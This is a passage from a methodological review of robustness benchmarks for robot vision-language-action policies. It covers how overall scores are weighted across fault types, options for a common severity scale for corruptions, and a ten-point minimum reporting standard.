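| UniVLA | 39.32 | 50.23% | 56.00% |

The averages in the last column are calculated here from the domain results of Chen and colleagues, who do not report them. UniVLA, for example, retains 39.49% of its clean success in vision, 58.18% in language, 55.70% in proprioception, 57.10% in action and 69.51% in environment, an average of 56.00%.

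UniVLA moves from seventh place to fifth because vision is by far its weakest domain. TBD-VLA and CogACT also change places. UniVLA ranks above OpenVLA-OFT whenever vision has less than about 30% of the total weight, assuming the other four domains share the rest equally.

The formula also affects the ranking. UniVLA ranks fifth by drop in points even when each type has equal weight, partly because it has the lowest clean rate. By plain mean, it ranks last under both weightings, with 39.7% when weighted by type and 44.2% when weighted by domain.

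The differences among the bottom three policies are small compared with the uncertainty in their clean rates, so none is clearly the worst at retaining its performance. However, the 5.8-point increase in UniVLA's score is not due to chance, because both figures come from the same episodes.

Weighting by type makes a policy's score depend on how finely the designers divide each kind of fault. If LIBERO-MOR counted motion blur and defocus blur as a single type, UniVLA's retained success would rise from 50.2% to 52.0%. Weighting by domain keeps each domain's share of the score the same however many types it contains, but it gives extra objects on the table 10% of the score and motion blur only 2%.

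### Weighting by number of tasks

The total score in LIBERO-Plus is the number of successes divided by all 10,030 altered tasks, so each category counts in proportion to its size (*MachEmbodied-U0*, 2026). Sensor noise makes up 16.0% of the tasks and background textures 10.7%. These shares reflect how many tasks the designers generated and kept, not how often a robot encounters each condition.

ABot-M0, the policy that Ma and colleagues tested, has a pooled score of 80.03%. Weighting the seven categories equally would give 81.22%, which is higher because ABot-M0 does best on lighting and background textures, the two smallest categories.

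In this benchmark, the choice between the two averages has little effect on rankings. Yin and colleagues list category results for 14 policies, and averaging the categories equally changes the policies' scores by −0.5 to +2.9 points but doesn't change their order. The categories are fairly similar in size, and most of the policies are several points apart.

Weights also affect scores within a category. The layout category in LIBERO-Plus includes tests that add irrelevant objects and tests that move the target object. Fei and colleagues found that five of their policies lost little performance when objects were added but much more when the target moved. The layout score of such a policy therefore depends on the proportion of each kind of test.

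Testing on a sample of tasks can change the mixture again. *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026) uses 1,506 LIBERO-Plus tasks, 15% of each suite. This keeps the suites in proportion, but the proportions of the seven categories depend partly on chance. At this sample size, a score near 80% also has a standard error of about one point, so small differences from published scores on the full benchmark mean little.

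### The case for a single score

A fixed score limits how selectively researchers can report their results. Hendrycks and Dietterich hoped that a standard dataset would prevent "moving goal posts and result cherry picking". If every paper has to report an average over the same corruptions, researchers cannot leave out those on which their method does badly. Chen and colleagues similarly defend equal weights as a transparent and reproducible basis for comparison.

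π0.5 retains more of its clean success than UniVLA in all five LIBERO-MOR domains, so no weighting of the domains could reverse their order.

A single score is useful for regression tests, in which developers check whether a new version of a policy is worse than the old one. Both versions face the same mixture of faults, so a broad decline will show up even if the weights don't match any real workplace, but a decline in one category may not show up. In *JevVLA* (2026), an adapted policy scores 80.15% on LIBERO-Plus, 1.52 points more than the baseline, but its success with altered backgrounds falls by 1.95 points, from 88.94% to 86.99%. That is a net loss of 21 tasks out of 1,076, which could be chance, but a developer who looked only at the total would have no reason to investigate.

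Checking every category separately also makes false alarms more likely. If each of seven independent checks has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95⁷ ≈ 30%. To guard against this, developers can use new random seeds to rerun any category that appears to have declined.

### Fitting the weights to a deployment

Chen and colleagues advise readers to examine the conditions that matter for their own application, since a robot with frequent communication delays has different needs from one that works in poor visibility. An operator can turn this advice into a score:

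Expected success = p₀S₀ + Σ p_f S_f,

where p₀ is the share of episodes without a fault, p_f is the share with fault f, and S_f is the success rate under that fault. Unlike the four scores above, this one usually gives most of the weight to clean performance.

Suppose 90% of a robot's episodes are clean and the rest have either delayed commands or motion blur. The LIBERO-MOR results, averaged over the three severity levels, give:

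| | π0.5 | TBD-VLA |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 97.0% | 95.5% |
| Delayed commands | 57.0% | 54.2% |
| Motion blur | 33.3% | 65.5% |
| Expected success with 8% delay, 2% blur | 92.5% | 91.6% |
| Expected success with 2% delay, 8% blur | 91.1% | 92.3% |

TBD-VLA becomes the better choice once motion blur affects more than about 4.7% of episodes, so an operator only needs to judge whether blur is more or less frequent than that. The threshold is uncertain because the clean rates have 90% of the weight and come from only 200 episodes each.

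The result depends on the severity of the blur as well as its frequency, and the calculation assumes that the three severity levels are equally common. At the mildest level, the two policies are almost equal, at 65.0% for π0.5 and 65.5% for TBD-VLA, so if nearly all the blur were mild, π0.5 would keep its lead. The formula also gives every failure the same weight, although dropping a glass may be worse than failing to pick it up.

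Publishing the full profile, which gives the success rate for every fault and level, lets operators apply their own weights. For LIBERO-MOR, the profile has 66 rates per policy plus the clean rate. It doesn't depend on assumptions about the deployment, but it often doesn't identify a best policy, and readers can still pick out the rows that suit them. A frequency-weighted score ranks the policies, but only for one mixture of faults.

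Researchers can publish a profile alongside overall scores calculated with several stated sets of weights. Ma and colleagues do this in a broader comparison of robot models that covers task success, training cost, deployment cost and the quality of the evidence. They use one balanced set of weights and two for users with limited training or deployment budgets, and they supply the raw measurements so that others can change the weights. They also withhold the overall score when a measurement is missing. That rule would also help with corruption averages. Fu and colleagues include glass blur in the average for only one of their four task suites, so a difference between that suite's average and another's may partly reflect whether glass blur was included.

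## The case for a standard severity scale

A standard severity scale would give "level 3" the same meaning for every corruption family and in every suite. The argument for building one has four premises:

- Researchers use robustness results to compare policies, corruption families and suites.
- Comparisons across families and suites need a shared measure of severity.
- The levels in current suites have no such measure.
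- Researchers could build one at an acceptable cost.

### What the scale would have to measure

Most papers compare policies, which requires no common severity scale as long as every policy faces the same settings. Many also compare families of corruption. In *Beyond Single-Axis Testing*, Sawada and Kasahara (2026) tested six policies on LIBERO-CTRL, which has six kinds of corruption at three levels. At the top level, UniVLA succeeded in 3.8% of episodes with an altered camera and 88.8% with altered lighting. A developer who reads this will probably work on camera changes first, but gentler camera changes might have reversed the result, so the comparison needs a shared measure of severity. Comparisons across suites are rarer, but Chen and colleagues suggest extending their comparison to other benchmarks and say this would require, among other things, matching the severity ranges.

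"Severity" can mean the size of a disturbance, its rarity or the harm it does, and these don't always match. An error of 50 mm in the reported hand pose is large, but in LIBERO-RIG it barely affects most policies. If severity means average harm, all families of disturbance are by definition equally harmful on average at each level. The scale could then show which policies are unusually weak against blur, but not whether blur is worse than delay for robots in general. If severity means size or rarity, that comparison can still be tested, but disturbances from different families may do very different amounts of harm at the same level. The second premise is therefore incomplete until its defenders say which kind of severity they mean.

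There is strong evidence that current severity levels lack a shared measure. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) warn that in *RoboCasa-Shift*, a suite of long household tasks, equal levels of different factors are not necessarily physically equivalent in magnitude. Cui and colleagues give a similar warning about LIBERO-RIG. *LIBERO-MAX* (2026), which tests how policies respond to changes in the scene, shows how much success can depend on the designers' choice of parameters. It runs each event with two fixed parameter settings. For each of 14 policies, the largest difference in success between two settings of the same event was between 12.2 and 36.4 points, though typical differences were smaller.

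Whether the cost is acceptable depends on what anchors the scale, meaning the outside quantity that fixes what each level stands for.

### Physical units and measured hardware error

One option is to state each corruption in degrees, millimetres or milliseconds and divide it by the normal error of working hardware. By this measure, the stochastic motion bias that Chattopadhyay and colleagues apply in RobustNav is 20 times the normal error of a real wheeled robot, in both distance and angle. Over 20 forward moves, these errors add up to a standard deviation of about 0.45 m, compared with 0.02 m at the normal size. The robot has to stop within 0.2 m of its goal, so it would usually miss if it could not correct its course.

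The robot's success rate fell only slightly, from 98.82% to 94.72% on point-goal tasks and from 31.05% to 30.87% on object-goal tasks. So an error many times larger than normal doesn't necessarily reduce performance much.

The effect of a given multiple also depends on which errors the baseline includes. RobustNav also tests a second noise model for the same kind of robot. This model, from the PyRobot software, adds sideways slipping and drift. At its normal strength, it cut SPL from 83.13 to 67.79, a larger drop than the first model's random errors caused at 20 times their normal strength (to 76.95). The robots had trained with the first model's normal errors, which may explain part of the difference.

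Plain physical units, without the division, are cheap to adopt. Photographers measure exposure in stops, each of which halves or doubles the light. *AegisBench* (2026), a test of software that finds people in aerial search-and-rescue photographs, gives its low-light levels in this unit. LIBERO-CTRL also grades its changes in light intensity in stops, and the light factors of LIBERO-MOR and RoboCasa-Shift convert to stops with one logarithm each:

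| Suite | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-MOR (shadow) | 0.15 stops | 0.64 stops | 1.56 stops |
| RoboCasa-Shift (illumination) | 0.32 stops | 0.74 stops | 1.32 stops |
| LIBERO-CTRL (largest change in intensity) | 0.5 stops | 1.0 stop | 2.0 stops |
| AegisBench (low light) | 1.60 stops | 2.94 stops | 4.47 stops |

AegisBench's mildest level removes about as much light as LIBERO-MOR's strongest. The match is approximate because LIBERO-MOR dims the main light more than the ambient light and also shifts its direction, while AegisBench darkens finished photographs. The table still makes the two levels comparable, whereas going by level numbers alone would wrongly suggest that AegisBench's mildest level is the weaker one.

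An error measured in stops can't be compared directly with one measured in degrees, and no physical unit measures how severe a reworded instruction is. Dividing each error by the component's normal error would put stops and degrees on one scale, but someone must first measure that normal error for each component. The LIBERO suites cite no such measurements for their arms and cameras.

### Frequency in deployment

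A severity level could instead be the magnitude that a fault exceeds in a given share of operating hours. Suppose a warehouse logs 10,000 robot-hours. The scene camera is more than 5° out of place in 100 of those hours, and commands arrive more than 150 ms late in 100 of them. The 1% level is then 5° for the camera and 150 ms for delay. If a policy keeps 95% of its clean success rate with the camera 5° out of place but only 40% with a 150 ms delay, delay is the more urgent problem at that site.

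This anchor works for any fault whose magnitude someone can log, including typing errors in instructions. *RoboStressBench*, which tests how vision-language models cope with difficult physical scenes, criticizes existing benchmarks for including some perturbations that rarely appear in realistic robot settings. The anchor would address that problem too. Combinations of faults can also be placed on the scale by how often they occur together. If the two faults in the warehouse were independent, both would exceed their 1% levels in 0.01% of hours. Collisions that damage several parts at once would make the combination more common.

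The main obstacle is a lack of data. *AegisBench* did not fit its mild-to-severe levels to real incidents, and it does not claim that any level matches a particular event. Even a long log may hold little information about rare faults. The 100 hours with a displaced camera might all come from one knock that nobody noticed for four days. In that case, the 1% level would rest on a single incident. The level could be very different in another warehouse, and a better camera bracket would also change it. Any standard of this kind would therefore have to name the population of robots it describes.

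### Distance between images

Several formulas measure how much a corruption changes a picture. Structural similarity (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and structure in small patches of two images. LPIPS compares the features that a neural network extracts from the two images. Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares the features of two collections of images, and a lower value means the collections are more alike.

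FID offers a way to check synthetic corruptions against real ones. *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models Against Image Corruptions*, which introduces a benchmark called MLLM-IC, applied level 2 motion blur to 4,913 sharp photographs from a dataset that also contains really blurred versions of them:

| Collections compared | FID |
|---|---|
| Synthetic blur and real blur | 15.9 |
| Sharp and real blur | 22.9 |
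| Sharp and synthetic blur | 26.8 |

The paper describes the study as preliminary but calls the synthetic blur a faithful approximation, which seems generous. The synthetic images are closer to the real blurred images than the sharp ones are, but their distance is still 69% of the distance between sharp and real. The experiment covers one level of one corruption and does not test whether models make the same errors on both kinds of blur. A useful follow-up for robots would be to run a policy with a camera that really shakes and compare its performance loss with the loss under the synthetic filter.

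MLLM-IC also anchors its severity scale to human vision. Where a corruption has no natural upper limit, its top level is the strongest setting at which people can still recognise the image. Many corruptions therefore share a rule for setting severity, but their effects on models still differ. Eleven models average 65.0% on clean images, 55.1% under blur and 63.9% under geometric changes.

No image distance can grade friction or delay. Rotating the command frame by 25° cuts success in LIBERO-RIG to 27.9%, yet the first image of an episode is identical to the clean one, so any image distance between the two is zero. Image distance can also mislead for camera corruptions. A drastic loss of brightness changes a picture far more than light glass blur does, but Saxena and colleagues found that models lost about five times as many points with the blur.

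A measure taken from the policy itself may track the loss of task success more closely. *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) measures how well uncertainty scores separate corrupted starting observations from clean ones. For three scores, the rank correlation between this separation and the loss of success was 0.75 to 0.79. However, mild image noise raised some scores without any observed loss of success. The method also uses only the start of an episode, so it would miss a fault that appears once the arm moves.

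*AegisBench* uses image statistics more modestly. Each corruption has a statistic that must either rise or fall consistently from one severity level to the next, and the designers always check it on the same 20 photographs. This check can show that a corruption's levels are out of order, but it doesn't compare one family of corruptions with another.

### The losses of a reference policy

A drop in success rate can be measured for every family of corruption, so a designer could pick a released policy and find the magnitude at which each corruption lowers its success rate to, say, half the clean rate. Interpolation between the published LIBERO-MOR levels puts that point for π0.5 at a blur filter of about 7 pixels or at about 18% of the image covered. Those two settings would be equally severe on a scale that used π0.5 as its reference.

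A different reference model would give a different scale. OpenVLA-OFT loses half its success at about 6 pixels of blur and UniVLA does so before 5 pixels, while TBD-VLA still keeps more than half at 15. All of these thresholds are probably too low because of the unexplained losses at LIBERO-MOR's mildest level.

Other robot research already uses reference policies. *Where Small Mistakes Matter* (2026), which looks for the moments in a task when errors do the most damage, runs a frozen policy to choose the size of its disturbances. A disturbance too small to affect success is uninformative, while one large enough to always cause failure makes every moment look critical. *RobustRLlib* (2026), a benchmark for robust reinforcement learning, normalises scores using published, fixed reference values, some of which come from a reference policy.

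The computation is manageable. Calibrating 22 families at five magnitudes, with 200 episodes at each magnitude, would take 22,000 episodes per reference policy, less than a quarter of the number Chen and colleagues ran. But the reference policy must be competent on the clean tasks. Wang and colleagues screened two other released policies for their suite, and these succeeded in only 1 and 2 of 40 clean attempts, so the main results cover only GR00T N1.5.

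A reference policy also makes similar policies look good. Suppose X-VLA were the reference. Rotating the command frame by 25° barely affects it, so the "half" level for that fault would lie beyond 25°, while for camera rotation it would lie below 10°. Every other policy would face extreme frame rotations and mild camera rotations. X-VLA would look evenly robust because the levels were set according to its own weaknesses. Averaging over a varied panel of policies would reduce this bias. The scale would still become outdated as policies improve, as would any score that depends on a reference model, such as the mean corruption error.

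Corruptions that lower success equally may also cause different failures. In RoboCasa-Shift, camera rotation at level 2 and blur at level 1 both lowered success by 18.8 points. Among the episodes that succeeded when clean but failed when corrupted, 19.0% failed at the first stage of the task with the rotated camera and 36.4% with blur. These percentages fit counts of about 4 in 21 and 8 in 22, so chance could explain the difference, but the same comparison would be informative with more episodes.

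### The losses of a controller that knows the fault

A controller given the true state and full details of the fault can show how much harder the fault makes the task itself. Severity would be the share of its normal success rate that this controller loses under the fault. Cui and colleagues come close to measuring this when they replay human demonstrations with a correction for the fault. The corrected replays reached 93% to 107% of their normal success rate with the command frame rotated by 10° or 25°, and 94% to 100% with commands 50% too strong or too weak. Each rate comes from only 20 replays per task suite, so results above 100% are due to chance.

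On this scale, a 25° frame rotation has a severity near zero because the arm can still do everything the task requires. The rotation still cuts the policies' success to 27.9%, because the fault is hard to discover. The anchor therefore separates physical difficulty from the difficulty of adapting, but it is a poor predictor of how much a policy's success will fall.

A controller that reads the true state cannot serve as the reference for grading sensor corruptions, because it never uses the image. A fairer reference would receive the blurred image and a description of the blur, but nobody knows the best performance possible with that input. Training a policy further under the corruption, as Chattopadhyay and colleagues did, gives only a lower bound on that performance.

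The result also depends on how good the controller is. Cui and colleagues first replayed commands without feedback at altered control rates, which made even mild settings look impossible. They then switched to a controller that rereads the arm's position at every step, but it also failed on conditions that some policies solved.

### The magnitude at which success halves

The remaining option is to drop levels and report, for each policy and corruption, the magnitude at which success falls to half its clean value. The data in *Where Small Mistakes Matter* allow a simple example. A policy that stacks cubes received random errors of up to ε in every coordinate of every command:

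| ε | 0 | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 72% | 64% | 42% | 24% | 14% | 0% |

Half of 72% is 36%, and linear interpolation between the success rates at ε = 0.003 and ε = 0.005 puts that crossing at ε ≈ 0.0037. Each rate comes from 50 episodes, so the 42% at ε = 0.003 has a standard error of 7 points, and the true crossing might lie below 0.003. More episodes near the crossing would help locate it better than more episodes at ε = 0.02, where the policy always fails.

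A robot arm's success rate can rise as severity increases. On LIBERO-Spatial, Cui and colleagues found that π0 succeeded in 96.6% of clean episodes and in 65.0%, 43.8% and 48.0% with the scene camera moved through arcs of 20°, 35° and 50°. Half the clean rate is 48.3%. Success first falls to that level at about 32°, but is almost back to it at 50°. Excluding control rate, success rose at least once with increasing severity in 82 of 304 combinations of policy, task suite and fault. Reports should therefore say that they give the first crossing.

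Suites can report half-success magnitudes without agreeing on severity levels, and the results are comparable between suites that use the same operation and the same tasks. However, the magnitudes can't be compared across corruption families, because 32° of camera movement and 7 pixels of blur have no common unit. Ratios between policies don't solve this problem, because they depend on the choice of unit. For example, if one policy tolerates noise with twice the standard deviation that another does, it tolerates four times the variance.

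It isn't always possible to give the magnitude at which success halves. A motor that either works or fails has no intermediate settings, and X-VLA's success under frame rotation doesn't halve in the tested range, so its entry would have to be "more than 25°". An operator may also find half of clean success far too low to be useful. Cui and colleagues' 80% pass mark is closer to a working requirement.

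### LIBERO-CTRL's common radius

LIBERO-CTRL is the closest thing yet to a scale that spans families. Sawada and Kasahara divide each parameter's change Δpᵢ by a fixed scale σᵢ and define severity as the length of the resulting vector:

uᵢ = Δpᵢ / σᵢ

r = √(u₁² + u₂² + …)

The radius r is 2, 4 and 8 at levels 1, 2 and 3. For the camera, σ is 3.48° for sideways movement around the scene and 4.77° for vertical movement. At level 3, a purely sideways change is 27.9°. An equal split changes each parameter by 8/√2 ≈ 5.7σ, which is about 20° sideways and 27° vertically. Each level has ten presets with the same radius but different directions, so every episode at a level has the same nominal severity.

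To set the severity scales for command errors, the team replayed a fixed list of commands with and without each error and chose σ so that the hand strayed by about 10, 20 and 40 mm at the three levels. By that measure, commands 8.3% too strong, a frame misaligned by 7.2° and a lag of 130 ms are equally severe. This makes it possible to convert between three faults that LIBERO-RIG and LIBERO-MOR grade in unrelated units.

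The conversion has limits because it relies on a fixed list of commands, which cannot react to errors as a policy can. In LIBERO-CTRL's units, LIBERO-RIG's level 3 faults come to about 18 to 22 for commands 20% too strong or too weak, and about 11 for a frame rotated by 10°. The strength fault should therefore be worse, but the policies succeeded in 90.8% of episodes with it and 75.2% with the rotated frame. The conversion extrapolates well beyond LIBERO-CTRL's top level, and LIBERO-RIG also caps commands that become too large. Still, the result fits a hypothesis from Cui and colleagues that strength errors don't build up when a policy measures each movement from the arm's current position.

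The timing of errors matters as well. *RACE* (2026), a paper on choosing among saved versions of a policy, compared two disturbances with the same average prediction error on a task with a box and lid. One added small errors throughout, and the other added larger errors only while the robot was aligning the lid. Over 50 paired episodes, the larger errors during alignment lowered success more.

The radius also means different things in different families. For cameras, lighting and image noise, σ comes from ranges the designers chose beforehand. For the arm's starting pose, it comes from the spacing between LIBERO's own starting positions. Instructions have three grades of rewording instead of a radius. At r = 8, UniVLA scores 3.8% with a moved camera and 88.8% with altered lighting, but the shared radius doesn't make those changes equally severe, because each depends on a range the designers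 chose.

Readers also cannot work out the severity of a combination from its parts. Sawada and Kasahara applied all six corruptions at once to the same 400 starting configurations they had used for single corruptions. At the middle level, OpenVLA-OFT failed only under the combination in 13.50% of configurations. In another 13.75%, it failed under at least one corruption alone but succeeded under all six together. The share of configurations with a failure therefore differed by only 0.25 percentage points between the single and combined tests, although the outcome changed in 27.25% of them.

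This work only partly supports the fourth premise. Researchers can already state magnitudes in shared units, check their order with little effort, and calibrate related faults against one measurement, as LIBERO-CTRL does for command errors. A single number that covers blur, friction and language would need either deployment logs, which the current suites lack, or a reference policy, whose own weaknesses would become part of the scale.

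### Objections to a standard

Publishing a standard encourages developers to train on it. OFT-Plus illustrates the risk, since it improved on the camera faults in its training but hardly at all on other faults. Every public benchmark has this problem, but a shared one would concentrate developers' efforts on a single list of faults. A standard scale can still leave the test settings open. If it defines camera rotation in degrees, testers can use 7° one year and 12° the next, and they can withhold whole families of faults as well as particular magnitudes. Training on the full range of faults that a robot will meet in service is also desirable, but it is misleading to present the result as robustness to unfamiliar faults.

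Robots may also differ too much to share a scale. An error of 0.1 m is half the success radius of a navigating robot, but it would make an arm miss a cup. A five-step delay lasts 250 ms at LIBERO's 20 Hz but only 50 ms at 100 Hz. Relative units solve some of these problems. For example, *AegisBench* defines blur length per 1,000 pixels of the image's longer side, so the blur stays proportional to the image at any resolution. Position errors could similarly be expressed as fractions of the task's tolerance. But each conversion requires a judgement about what matters for the task, and an arm and a wheeled robot may need different ones. This is a strong objection to a universal scale, but a much weaker one to a scale for tabletop arms alone.

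A third worry is that the field would fix the scale too early. Designers still misjudge which faults are serious, as Cui and colleagues did with control rate, and results from two suites differ widely on the harm done by pose noise. Early choices can also last a long time. Robot researchers still use ImageNet-C's five levels, although they were meant for still images. The best protection is to standardise how papers record faults before standardising the scale. Later researchers can place a result on any scale they devise if the paper reports that the camera turned by 10°, but not if it reports only "level 3".

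### A minimum reporting standard

Current suites already contain nearly all the practices that such a record needs, though no suite has all of them. A paper that reports robustness to corruption should include at least the following:

1. **The operation and its parameters.** Give the values in physical units where they exist, the point of entry into the control loop, the cameras affected, the duration and the rule for random draws. Chen and colleagues supply most of this in a data file. Image corruptions also need the resolution and whether they come before or after resizing.

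2. **The origin of the magnitudes.** Say whether they come from measured hardware, deployment logs, a reference policy or the designers' judgement. Where nothing links the families, repeat the warning that equal levels are not equally severe.

3. **A check of the order, made before testing.** Wang and colleagues set their levels by inspecting rendered images and starting states without running any policy, then froze them. They also reuse each random direction at all three levels for camera and base shifts, so that only the size of the change differs.

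4. **Matched clean runs.** Use the same tasks, starting states, time limits and policy seeds, and include a run with the corruption at zero strength. NORA does not use the wrist camera, yet 30 of its 2,000 outcomes changed when Cui and colleagues altered that camera. Differences of that size say nothing about the policy.

5. **Success at every level.** Report the clean rate beside the corrupted ones, the number of episodes, and how many outcomes changed in each direction. In one camera condition of RoboCasa-Shift, average success did not change at all, although 8 of 80 paired episodes had different outcomes.

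6. **Uncertainty that treats tasks as the unit.** A claim that a level is harmless needs a margin as well. Cui and colleagues require the whole 95% interval for retained success to lie above 95%. Level 1 of LIBERO-RIG passes, and level 2, at 90.7%, does not.

7. **Evidence that the task remains possible.** Report at least one success, by any policy or controller, under each condition.

8. **The tolerated magnitude.** State the pass mark, and write "more than" or "less than" where the tested range does not contain the crossing.

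9. **Training exposure.** List any corruptions in the suite that the policy met during training, including milder versions.

10. **The weights behind any overall score.** Publish the individual results with it, so that readers can apply weights of their own.
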